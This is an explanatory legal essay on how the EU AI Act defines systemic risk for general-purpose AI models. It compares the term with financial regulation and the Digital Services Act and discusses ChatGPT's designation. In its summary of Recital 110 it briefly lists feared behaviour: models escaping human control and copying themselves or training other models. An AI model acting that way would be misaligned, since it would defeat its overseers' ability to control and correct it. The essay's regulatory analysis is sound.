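# Systemic Risk in the Regulation of General-Purpose AI: Its Definition and Its Place in Risk-Based Law

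## General-purpose models and the two sets of rules in the EU AI Act

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. One set of its rules covers AI systems, meaning the products and services that people use, and is stricter for more dangerous uses. The other set covers general-purpose AI models. These are trained models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, that can do many different tasks and that companies use to build many products. All companies that put such models on the EU market must document them and disclose information about them. A smaller group, whose models the Act classes as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", must also test the models for dangers, reduce the dangers they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack.

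Systemic risk is an older term from financial regulation, where it means the risk that a whole system breaks down. The AI Act defines the term in its own way, and developers whose models meet the definition have extra duties. Critics object that the definition has no precise meaning, and that this class of developers does not fit a law whose other rules are based on the likelihood and severity of harm. Both objections depend on how the two sets of rules work and why the Act has two.

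### Models and systems

A language model is a very large set of numbers that a company adjusts by training on text, until a computer can use them to answer questions, summarise documents or write code. According to the Act's preamble, which the European Commission quotes in its answers to common questions about the law, models "do not constitute AI systems on their own". To become part of an AI system, a model must be combined with other components, such as a user interface.

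Suppose one company trains a language model and sells access to it. A second company uses the model in a recruitment tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants. A third uses the same model in a homework helper that explains fractions to schoolchildren. Under the definitions in the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, the first company is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, and the other two are providers of AI systems. They are also "downstream providers" because their systems integrate a model. An employer that uses the recruitment tool in its business is a "deployer".

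Some risks are confined to one product built on a general-purpose model. If a recruitment tool ranks women below equally qualified men, it harms job applicants but not pupils who use another product built on the same model. Other risks come from the model itself. If it can give competent help with breaking into computer networks, every product built on it may offer that help unless somebody prevents it, and the company that trained the model is usually best placed to do so.

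Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of systems by its provider or other companies. How the provider sells it makes no difference. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are brought to market.

The same company can be subject to both sets of rules. A developer that trains a model and offers it to the public as a chatbot is the provider of both a model and a system, and the definition of a downstream provider expressly includes companies that use their own models. The Act has no separate category for AI agents, which take actions such as running programs or placing orders. According to the Commission, an agent will typically contain at least one general-purpose model and will usually count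 as a system because it has some form of interface, so both sets of rules can apply to it.

### Risk and the tiers for systems

Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. Engineers and insurers often multiply the two. A one-in-ten chance of losing €10,000 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing €1 million are then equal risks, since both come to €1,000. The Act does not prescribe a formula, and it has no common unit for comparing, say, an injury with an act of discrimination.

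The legislature did most of the weighing of risk for AI systems in advance and wrote down the results as lists of uses. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, describes the Act as "product safety legislation at heart". It treats AI systems as products whose makers must ensure they are safe, with requirements that become stricter as the risk rises through four tiers.

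Prohibited practices are at the top. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists nine of them, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. The ninth and newest covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent.

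The next tier is high-risk systems, and a system can fall into it in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that is covered by an EU safety law listed in Annex I and needs an outside assessment, as with AI in robot-assisted surgery. It can also have a use listed in Annex III, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams or assessing creditworthiness. The listed uses fall within eight sensitive areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. Providers of high-risk systems must run a risk management system, keep logs, control the quality of their data, provide for human oversight and register the system in an EU database. A provider can keep an Annex III system out of this tier if the system poses no significant risk, but it must document that judgement, and an authority may ask to see it.

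The third tier carries only transparency duties. Chatbot providers must ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine, and those who publish deepfakes must label them. Systems outside the three tiers face no requirements. In *Risk levels*, the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's federal network regulator, gives email spam filters and computer games as examples of applications without particular risks. When the Commission prepared its proposal, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

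In the example above, the recruitment tool is high-risk, while the homework helper only has to make clear to pupils that no human is answering. If the third company adds a function that scores exams, its product becomes high-risk, even though the model inside has not changed. The tier depends on what the Act calls the "intended purpose", meaning the use for which the provider intends the system, as shown by its instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

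### How models came into the Act

The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by intended purpose, which works well if the company that brings a product to market knows what the product is for. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Six days later the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its negotiating position.

A chatbot that can draft contracts, correct code and answer questions about a rash has no single intended purpose. The 2021 scheme left two ways to regulate the model behind such a chatbot. The law could treat the model as high-risk because somebody might use it to select job applicants, but that would have put almost every capable model in the strict tier, regardless of how customers used it. Or the law could ignore the model until somebody built a high-risk product on it, but the whole burden would then have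 fallen on downstream companies, which typically did not choose the training data and cannot retrain the model.

In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed separate provisions for "foundation models". Its negotiating text, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, describes these as models "trained on broad data at scale". The text defines risk in exactly the same words as Article 3(2) of the final Act. It also defined "significant risk", taking account of severity, intensity, probability, duration and the number of people the risk could affect. The final list of definitions omits "significant risk" and replaces "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model".

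Parliament and Council reached agreement on 9 December 2023, after three days of talks. Parliament adopted the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council followed on 21 May. Chapter V (Articles 51 to 56) covers general-purpose models separately from the Act's four risk tiers. The Act classifies these models by whether they have systemic risk, never as "high-risk".

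### The two levels of model duties

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, gives every provider of a general-purpose model four duties. The provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and on the results of its evaluations, and must supply this on request to a national authority or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models. It must give downstream providers enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits and to meet their own obligations, though it may protect its trade secrets. The company behind the recruitment tool depends on this information because it is responsible for a product whose main component somebody else made. The provider must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect the reservations rights holders use to keep their works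 out of text and data mining. Lastly, it must publish a summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

The two documentation duties do not apply to models released under a free and open-source licence if their weights (the numbers adjusted in training), architecture and usage information are public. Models with systemic risk do not qualify for this exemption. None of the four duties requires a provider to look for dangers in its model or reduce them.

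A general-purpose model is classed as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes above a certain amount of training compute, or if the Commission designates it. Providers must notify the Commission when they know that they are developing such a model, and Article 55 gives them four further duties.

The provider must evaluate the model using standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. This includes conducting and documenting adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the model do what it should not.

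The provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must assess and mitigate systemic risks "at Union level", including their sources. These risks may stem from the model's development, release or use, so the duty covers more than what customers do with a finished product.

The provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system* that leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Because this definition refers to systems rather than models, a model provider may need to track harm from products that other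 companies sell.

Finally, it must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the provider's safeguards.

The Act states these duties broadly and leaves the detail to other documents. Until a harmonised European standard exists, providers may rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but a provider that does not follow it must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. According to the European Commission, most providers of the most advanced models have signed the code.

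### The timetable and the amendment of 2026

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not enforce them. That year, the AI Office received information from providers and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them. It still prefers to start with these dialogues. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to demand information and access to a model for evaluation, require a provider to mitigate risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

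The Commission can also fine providers. Under *Article 101*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and it considers any commitments the provider has made under a code of practice when setting the amount. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) that the first formal requests for information went out on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect.

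The rules for high-risk systems were also due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They did so because the technical standards and the national authorities that were to supervise the rules were late. The current dates are as follows.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
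| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's enforcement powers over model providers; transparency duties for systems |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition, on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
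| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for the products in Annex I |

The amending regulation leaves Articles 51 to 55 and the article on fines as the legislature passed them in 2024. Its only change to the chapter on models is to Article 56(6), on codes of practice. Previously, the Commission could approve a code by an implementing act, a formal legal instrument. It now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the assessment. According to the regulation's preamble, the reason for the change is that such codes have limited legal effect and, unlike harmonised standards, create no presumption that a provider who follows them complies with the law. Articles 53 and 55 still refer to an "approved" code, although the approval procedure no longer exists.

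Some changes outside the chapter affect model providers. The revised Article 25(4) includes suppliers of AI models among the third parties that must specify, in a written agreement with the provider of a high-risk system, the information and technical access that the provider needs. The new Article 75(1) gives the AI Office sole supervision of most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying model, with exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. If the company that trained the language model in the example sells its own recruitment tool, the AI Office will supervise both. If an independent company makes the tool, a national authority will supervise the tool and the AI Office will supervise the model.

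This adds to the work of an office whose capacity was already in question. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, published by Lawfare, cites a report in which the organisation Pour Demain found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise models by 2030. The amended Act requires the office to have adequate resources but does not specify a figure.

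Postponing the high-risk rules does not directly affect the AI Office's powers over models, as Lawfare pointed out while the amendment was under negotiation. The legislature added the chapter on models last, but in effect it now takes hold before the high-risk rules. The Commission can already fine a provider that fails to assess its model's systemic risks, while the high-risk rules will not bind the maker of a tool that ranks job applicants until December 2027.

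## Systemic risk in finance and in platform law

Bank regulators used the term "systemic risk" for decades before the AI Act applied it to models. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, trace it from the financial economics of the 1980s and 1990s into the Lamfalussy Report of 1990. In that report, central bankers studied how banks settle payments among themselves. If a bank fails in the middle of the day, other banks may not receive transfers they were counting on, and may then be unable to make their own. An EU directive of 1998 dealt with the same problem. After the financial crisis of 2008, the EU defined systemic risk in law and set up the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) to monitor the whole financial system.

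### Definitions in finance

One of the most cited definitions of systemic risk, from a 2003 article by the economist George Kaufman and the legal scholar Kenneth Scott, is the probability that an entire system breaks down, rather than some part of it. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) quotes more of their definition, which includes a test of whether most or all of the parts move together. For example, a fall in one bank's shares probably means that bank is in trouble, but if every bank's shares fall in step, the trouble may be systemic.

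The legal scholar Steven Schwarcz defines systemic risk as the probability that an event will set off "a series of successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets".

The 2010 EU regulation that created the ESRB defines systemic risk by its consequences, as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could have "serious negative consequences for the internal market and the real economy" (Article 2(c)). A collapse that hurt only banks would meet Kaufman and Scott's definition but not the regulation's. Under the same article, all types of financial intermediaries, markets and infrastructure may be systemically important to some degree.

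A bank's failure may not meet any of these definitions. If fraud ruins a small lender, its owners lose their money and another bank takes over its customers, but the failure may not affect anyone else.

### A cascade of bank failures

Suppose there are four banks, each with €5 billion of capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses first. Bank A has borrowed €20 billion from bank B, B has borrowed the same amount from C, and C has borrowed the same amount from D. When a bank fails, its depositors have first claim on what is left, so the bank that lent to it bears the losses that capital cannot cover. A failed bank also has to sell assets in a hurry and loses another €4 billion doing so. House prices now fall, and A loses €12 billion on its mortgages.

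| Bank | Initial loss (€bn) | Absorbed by capital | Added by forced sales | Passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 5 | 4 | 11, to B |
| B | 11 | 5 | 4 | 10, to C |
| C | 10 | 5 | 4 | 9, to D |
| D | 9 | 5 | 4 | 8, to D's depositors or their insurer |

All four banks fail, and a loss of €12 billion has grown to €28 billion. B, C and D made no bad mortgages. An examiner who checked D's own customers would have found sound loans and enough capital to cover them, because D failed as a result of mortgages made by A, three banks away.

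The outcome changes if the same banks lend to each other differently. Suppose A borrows its €20 billion in equal parts from B, C and D, which owe one another nothing. A still fails and passes on €11 billion, but each lender loses less than €3.7 billion and survives. But if A's mortgage loss is €20 billion instead of €12 billion, it passes on €19 billion, each lender loses about €6.3 billion, and all three fail at once. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi proved more generally in 2015 that dense links make a financial network safer against small shocks and more fragile against large ones.

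Losses can also spread between banks that have never lent to each other. A's forced sales may push down the price of bonds that other banks hold. Depositors who see A fail may withdraw money from a sound bank because they cannot tell that it is sound. Hacker and colleagues cite historical work on how local failures in the 1930s set off runs across the financial system.

Carey says that systemic risk in finance is endogenous, meaning it arises inside the system, while Hacker and colleagues say the initial shock can come from inside or outside. The example partly supports both views, because the fall in house prices came from outside the banks, but loans between the banks and forced sales more than doubled the loss.

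### The Basel scores

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a forum of central banks and bank supervisors, first published a method for scoring the systemic importance of large banks in 2011 and last made major changes to it in 2018. The method has five equally weighted categories, most with several indicators.

| Category | Weight | Indicators and their weights |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 20% | Total exposures (20%) |
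| Interconnectedness | 20% | Claims on other financial institutions; debts to them; securities the bank has issued (6.67% each) |
| Substitutability | 20% | Assets held in custody for clients; payments processed (6.67% each); securities underwritten; trading volume (3.33% each) |
| Complexity | 20% | Privately negotiated derivatives; assets that are hard to value; securities held for trading or sale (6.67% each) |
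| Cross-border activity | 20% | Foreign claims; foreign liabilities (10% each) |

The substitutability score reflects how hard it would be for other firms to take over a bank's services. A bank that processes a large share of the world's payments scores highly even if its balance sheet is modest.

For each indicator, the committee divides the bank's amount by the total for a sample of about 75 of the world's largest banks. The score is the weighted sum of these shares, multiplied by 10,000:

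score = 10,000 × Σ wᵢ (xᵢ / Xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the bank's amount for indicator i, Xᵢ is the sample total, and wᵢ is the weight. The committee caps the substitutability category so that it cannot dominate the result. For example, a bank might account for 3% of the sample total for size, 2.5% for interconnectedness, 4% for substitutability, 2% for complexity and 3.5% for cross-border activity. The average is 3%, so the bank scores 300. Banks that score 130 or more are listed as globally important and must hold extra capital, which rises in steps from 1% of risk-weighted assets to 3.5% for scores of 530 or more. The bank in the example must hold an extra 1.5%.

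The score reflects the links in the cascade only roughly, because its indicators measure how much a bank owes and is owed but do not identify the other parties. B and C have each lent €20 billion to another bank and borrowed €20 billion, so they look the same on these indicators, although B is one step from the bad mortgages and C is two. The score is also built on shares, so it does not change if every bank in the sample doubles its lending to the others, even though a failure could then do far more damage.

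The committee also chose to measure how much harm a bank's failure would do to the wider system rather than how likely the bank is to fail. In the AI Act's terms, the score covers severity but not probability.

### Disputes within finance

Hacker and colleagues describe systemic risk as well defined in finance. That description fits the core idea of cascading failure, but economists and regulators still disagree about how to measure systemic risk and what to do about it. Palumbo (2026) observes in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation* that defining the term for the supervision of financial institutions proved very complicated.

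One dispute is over which data to use. The equal weights in the Basel method are a policy choice, and banks publish the accounts behind the scores only periodically. The economist Viral Acharya and his co-authors instead use share prices to estimate how short of capital a bank would be in a crisis that left the whole system short of capital. Prices are available every day, but they can be steady during a boom, when banks are taking on the debts that later make them fail. Co-movement of the kind Kaufman and Scott describe is also ambiguous. Bank shares may fall together because the banks have lent to each other or because they have all lent to the same property developers, and these problems need different remedies.

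Courts and regulators have also had to decide whether the probability of failure matters. In 2014 the US Financial Stability Oversight Council designated the insurer MetLife as systemically important. A federal court rescinded the designation in 2016, partly because the council had not assessed how likely MetLife was to get into financial difficulty. The judge relied on the council's own guidance, so the ruling did not settle what systemic risk means in general. But it shows that a regulator's choice between measuring harm and measuring risk can decide whether a company has extra duties.

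Kaufman and Scott doubted that regulation always reduces systemic risk, and asked in their article's title whether bank regulators "retard or contribute to" it. If a lender expects the government to rescue a borrower, the lender has less reason to check whether the borrower is safe, and risky lending will increase.

### The wider notion of systemic risk

Outside finance, systemic risk has a broader meaning. According to Carey, a 2003 report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), *Emerging Systemic Risks in the 21st Century*, applies the term to risks that affect the systems on which a society depends, such as health care, transport, telecommunications and the environment. The report names demographic, environmental, technological and socioeconomic change as possible drivers. The technological factors include growing interconnection, the speed of change and shifts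 in the nature of the dangers. Carey gives the example of aircraft, which bring doctors and supplies to a disaster quickly but also carried COVID-19 around the world.

The German sociologist Ortwin Renn and others have tried to identify what such risks have in common. Carey draws four characteristics from this work, and a pandemic illustrates each of them. A pandemic is complex because the number of deaths depends on many interacting causes, including travel, housing and the state of hospitals. It is uncertain because chance plays a part, and even a good model cannot predict exactly when or where an outbreak will occur. It is ambiguous because experts who accept the same infection figures may interpret them differently. Its effects also spread well beyond their source. For example, a virus closes schools, and the closures keep parents from work.

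This account covers many more cases than the financial definitions, but it is harder to turn into a rule. A bank's losses appear on its balance sheet in euros, whereas health care and public debate have no common unit of loss, and nobody has agreed on the point at which public debate fails. A regulator could follow Renn and still not know how to score two risks on the same scale or where to set a threshold.

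### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 is the EU's law on online intermediaries, including social networks, marketplaces and search engines. According to Palumbo, the DSA and the AI Act are the first EU laws to apply the concept of systemic risk to social systems and values such as democracy and fundamental rights.

The DSA places duties to address systemic risk on online platforms and search engines that the Commission designates as "very large". Under Article 33, a service meets the threshold if it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. According to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, 28 services now have this status. At least once a year, their providers must assess the systemic risks that stem from the service's design, functioning or use. They must also take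 measures against those risks and submit to an outside audit, and the Commission supervises their compliance.

Article 34(1) lists four categories of risk to assess:

- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

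The DSA does not define systemic risk, and this list is not exhaustive. According to Palumbo, "systemic" may mean that a harm comes from a large technical system or that it affects a system in society. Suppose a platform's software wrongly deletes posts by a few hundred journalists. This is a systemic risk to freedom of expression under the first meaning, but under the second the provider has to ask whether the deletions make public debate worse, which is much harder to establish. Palumbo concludes that the law covers both, mainly because a separate category would be pointless if "systemic" meant only that a risk came from a system.

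Hacker and colleagues summarise earlier criticism that an open list of this kind gives the law flexibility but exposes its interpretation to political pressure and to bargaining with the platforms. Griffin (2025), in *Governing platforms through corporate risk management*, calls the protected values vaguely defined and contestable. Hacker and colleagues report her view that turning these values into concrete measures involves power struggles among regulators, companies, civil society and experts. Disinformation is an example of a gap that interpretation has filled. None of the four categories names it, yet *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* describes a strong consensus that it is one of the main systemic risks.

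The companies have considerable influence over this process because they write the assessments. According to Palumbo, the law also lets them decide which of the risks they find need mitigation and how to mitigate them, subject to the Commission's supervision. Voluntary instruments add to the uncertainty. Interface's *Soft Law, Hard Risks?* (2025) explains that no platform has to sign the codes of conduct under the DSA, but that the codes can have legal consequences in practice, and that the boundary between cooperation and obligation is unclear.

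Defenders can reply that annual assessments, audits and published findings will give the term a meaning over time. *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work* concedes that the DSA defines the risks and the remedies vaguely, but describes the process in its subtitle as a "virtuous loop". Article 35(2) also requires yearly public reports on the most prominent and recurrent risks. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together the national regulators, published the second on 1 July 2026, with a part on protecting minors. Despite their criticism, Hacker and colleagues think the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does.

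This process can clarify the term, but only after the duties have begun to apply. A bank can calculate its Basel score from its own accounts and the published totals. A platform can count its users to learn that Article 34 applies, but it cannot calculate whether it has assessed the right risks. The user threshold is also much cruder than the Basel method. It measures only reach, not whether people could switch to another service, and a platform with 46 million users has the same basic duties as one with 300 million.

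### ChatGPT under both laws

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, which put OpenAI under the systemic-risk rules of both laws. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the Commission's announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

There was little doubt that ChatGPT met the DSA's user threshold. In October 2025 OpenAI reported an average of 120.4 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature (Jahangir, 2025, *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA*), and the figure later rose to 159.1 million (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). It was less clear that a chatbot could count as a search engine. The DSA requires a search engine to be able, in principle, to search the whole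 web, which ChatGPT could do once OpenAI connected it to the internet. Leibniz-HBI, a media research institute in Hamburg, points out that the DSA's drafters had in mind services that distribute other people's content, while a chatbot also produces its own.

The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". Many conversations with it involve no web search, and lawyers disagree about how far the designation extends beyond search. Vermeulen and Lemoine, who argued for a designation as early as 2023, see a case for including the chat function because Article 34 covers risks from a service and its "related systems". They also note a precedent for a narrower approach, since the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not for its messaging.

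Some harms clearly belong under one law or the other. If ChatGPT searches the web before an election and gives many users the wrong voting date, the error falls within the DSA's category of civic discourse and elections. If the underlying model helps someone write software to attack a hospital, the AI Act's model duties apply, whichever product the person used. Hacker and colleagues describe risks under the DSA as spreading horizontally, from user to user, and those under the AI Act as spreading vertically, from a model into the services built on it. A model can therefore pose a systemic risk with few direct users, as Palumbo notes, but a platform below the DSA's user threshold has no systemic-risk duties.

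A teenager's emotional dependence on the chatbot is a harder case. The Next Web argues that such dependence is not a systemic risk under the AI Act, and that the DSA may not cover it either, because the designation rests on search. The claim about the AI Act is too confident, since the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions public health, but the risks singled out in its Code of Practice do not include dependence. The DSA's preamble does mention behavioural addiction, and the Commission has already used the DSA against Meta over addictive design aimed at children. OpenAI must assess the danger if the chat function is a related system. Otherwise the DSA, though the law best suited to this harm, may not cover the conversations in which it occurs.

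The choice of law also affects who can check how OpenAI handles systemic risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that the DSA lets vetted outside researchers request data to study these risks and judge the company's response to them. The AI Act's chapter on models gives outside researchers no comparable right.

Recital 118, in the AI Act's preamble, lets providers avoid duplicate work where the Act overlaps with the DSA. A provider that meets the DSA's systemic-risk duties for a very large platform or search engine is presumed to meet the AI Act's corresponding duties for a model embedded in it. The presumption lapses if significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. OpenAI might therefore rely on its DSA assessment for the effects of ChatGPT's answers on elections, but it would still have to test whether the model can help with cyberattacks.

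## The AI Act's definition, clause by clause

Unlike the DSA, the AI Act defines systemic risk, and the 2026 amendment left the definition unchanged. Article 3(65), in the European Commission's text, defines it as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have "a significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because of negative effects, whether they have already occurred or are "reasonably foreseeable", on fundamental rights, public health, safety, public security or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain".

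The chapter on models uses "systemic risk" to name the class of models whose providers have extra duties. The term also sets the subject of those duties, since Article 55 requires these providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks. If a danger falls outside the definition, Article 55 does not require even the provider of a very advanced model to look for it.

### The wording

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. This standard is relative, so a model that meets it may no longer do so once a more capable one is released. Similarly, a law on cars as fast as the fastest on sale would change its scope whenever a manufacturer released a faster one. The article does not specify how many models count as the most advanced, or which capabilities to compare, although a model may lead in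 mathematics and trail in biology.

The clause on the Union market joins its two grounds, reach and negative effects, with "or". On its face, a model with a very large number of users could therefore have a significant impact through reach alone. Some harm must still be possible, because Article 3(2) makes harm part of every risk. Foreseeable negative effects also count, so a regulator need not wait for an accident. Neither ground has a minimum probability.

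The Act does not define "value chain", but the term evidently covers the companies between a model's developer and the people who use the finished products. If a model rates women's CVs lower than men's, every recruitment tool built on it may inherit the bias. Losses spread differently among banks. In the four-bank example, each failure caused the next and added to the total loss, but a biased model can affect a hundred products even if none of them fails or has dealings with the others. Another difference, according to Carey, is that many risks of general-purpose models come from their contact with society.

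The value-chain clause fits some dangers only loosely. If a chatbot helps somebody make a toxin, the harm spreads through a population, not from one company to another. The model's ability to give such help does spread along the value chain, but the clause covers this case only if "risk" includes that ability.

The Act's preamble gives examples. Recitals do not bind anyone by themselves, but EU courts use them to interpret the articles. *Recital 110*, in the European Commission's text, begins with broad kinds of harm, such as major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It then lists dangers that "international approaches" have identified:

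- intentional misuse, and loss of control over models that do not act as people intend;
- lower barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- help with finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems;
- control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure;
- models that copy themselves or train other models;
- harmful bias and discrimination;
- disinformation and harm to privacy;
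- an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting up to a whole city, field of activity or community.

Only the chain reaction closely resembles systemic risk in finance. The list is also not exhaustive, and it mixes dangers that probably require a very capable model, such as self-replication, with bias and disinformation, which do not. According to the recital, systemic risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach" and also depend on other factors, including a model's autonomy, its access to tools and how easily its safeguards can be removed.

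### Three readings of "specific to"

Hacker and colleagues set out three senses in which a risk can be specific to the most advanced models. Each can be written as a comparison between F, the risk of a certain harm from the most advanced models, and O, the risk of the same harm from older or less capable ones.

| Reading | When a risk is "specific to" high-impact capabilities | Condition |
|---|---|---|
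| Category | Only the most advanced models pose this kind of risk | F > 0 and O = 0 |
| Level | The most advanced models pose a markedly higher risk | F much greater than O |
| Capability | The risk comes from something the most advanced models can do, even if other models can do it too | F > 0 |

Suppose an older model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people by one in 100,000, and a frontier model raises it by one in 1,000. The older model then adds 0.1 expected deaths a year, and the frontier model adds 10. Suppose also that each model causes 2,000 unfair rejections a year when employers use it to screen applicants. On the category reading, neither risk is systemic, because the older model poses both. On the level reading, the risk of an attack is systemic and the unfair rejections are not, however many there are. On the capability reading, both are systemic.

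Hacker and colleagues reject the category reading because it would exclude most of the familiar dangers from the definition, such as disinformation campaigns and cyberattacks, which people can also carry out with older models. The level reading fits better with Article 3(2), which defines risk in terms of probability and severity, both matters of degree, and with the statement in Recital 110 that systemic risks increase with capabilities.

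Hacker and colleagues would prefer a broader definition, such as the capability reading allows, but they conclude that the law supports the level reading. Article 51 links high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and training compute. They argue that those measures would make little sense if writing text or generating images counted as high-impact capabilities, because even weak models can do both. They add that the Code of Practice also describes the relevant capabilities more narrowly.

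They also rely on the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), which describe systemic risks as "specific to the most advanced" models. The guidelines allow a provider to argue that its model poses no systemic risk because it lacks high-impact capabilities, and they invite benchmark results as evidence. The existence of this defence is a good argument against the capability reading, because no provider of a language model could use it if producing text were a high-impact capability.

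The guidelines give less help in choosing between the category and level readings. They explain how to tell whether a model is among the most advanced, but not how to compare its risk with that of older models. The case for the level reading therefore depends mostly on Article 3(2) and Recital 110. The guidelines also do not bind providers. The European Commission will base its enforcement on them, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

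Even if the level reading is correct, the Act does not specify how far a model's risk must exceed that of older models. A regulator that accepted this reading would still have to decide whether twice the risk is enough, and which older models to use for the comparison.

### The impact on the "Union market"

Some serious harms are not economic, so it matters how broadly "Union market" is read. Hacker and colleagues distinguish a narrow reading, which covers only economic and commercial interests, from a broad one that also includes the rights and laws on which the market rests.

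The narrow reading has some support in the Act's origins. The EU modelled much of the Act on product safety law and adopted it mainly under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national rules for the internal market. But the DSA has the same legal basis and no market test for systemic risk, so Article 114 does not require one.

On the broad reading, law creates and limits the market. Citing scholarship that goes back to the economic historian Karl Polanyi, Hacker and colleagues argue that fundamental rights are among the rules that constitute the market. The Act's aims include protecting those rights, and its list of high-risk uses extends to areas with little commerce, such as law enforcement. The definition itself refers to a market impact "due to" negative effects on fundamental rights.

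Hacker and colleagues admit that the words "due to" are ambiguous, because they could also make the market impact a separate element that a regulator must prove. If a model produced false accusations against thousands of private individuals, the violation of their rights can count as the market impact on the broad reading, while on the narrow reading the Commission would need evidence of an economic effect, such as lost jobs or a loss of trust that reduced trade.

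*Amazon v. European Commission* (2025) gives the broad reading some indirect support. Palumbo explains in *What makes a risk "systemic"?* that the EU court treated systemic risks under the DSA as large-scale risks to society and rejected an analogy with finance. But the case did not concern the AI Act, whose definition expressly mentions the market.

The dispute may matter less than it appears, because a harm that affects millions of people usually costs money, and the definition does not require the economic effect to be the most important one. The narrow reading would mainly exclude harms to dignity, privacy and reputation, which can be severe for the victims but barely affect economic statistics.

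### Whether high-impact capabilities are enough

A separate dispute is whether high-impact capabilities alone place a model in the class, or whether the model must also pose a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it.

The classification rule suggests that capabilities are enough to put a model in the systemic-risk class. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a model belongs to the class if it meets "any of the following conditions": it has high-impact capabilities, or the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The article does not require proof of a risk. The preamble supports this reading. Under *Recital 111*, in the European Commission's text, a model "should be considered to present systemic risks" if it has high-impact capabilities, and *Recital 112*, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, refers to a presumption.

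Hacker and colleagues read Article 51 together with the definition and conclude that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for a model to be classified as having systemic risk. They argue that if these capabilities were sufficient, a model would be classified this way even if it posed no systemic risk, for example because its safeguards were nearly perfect.

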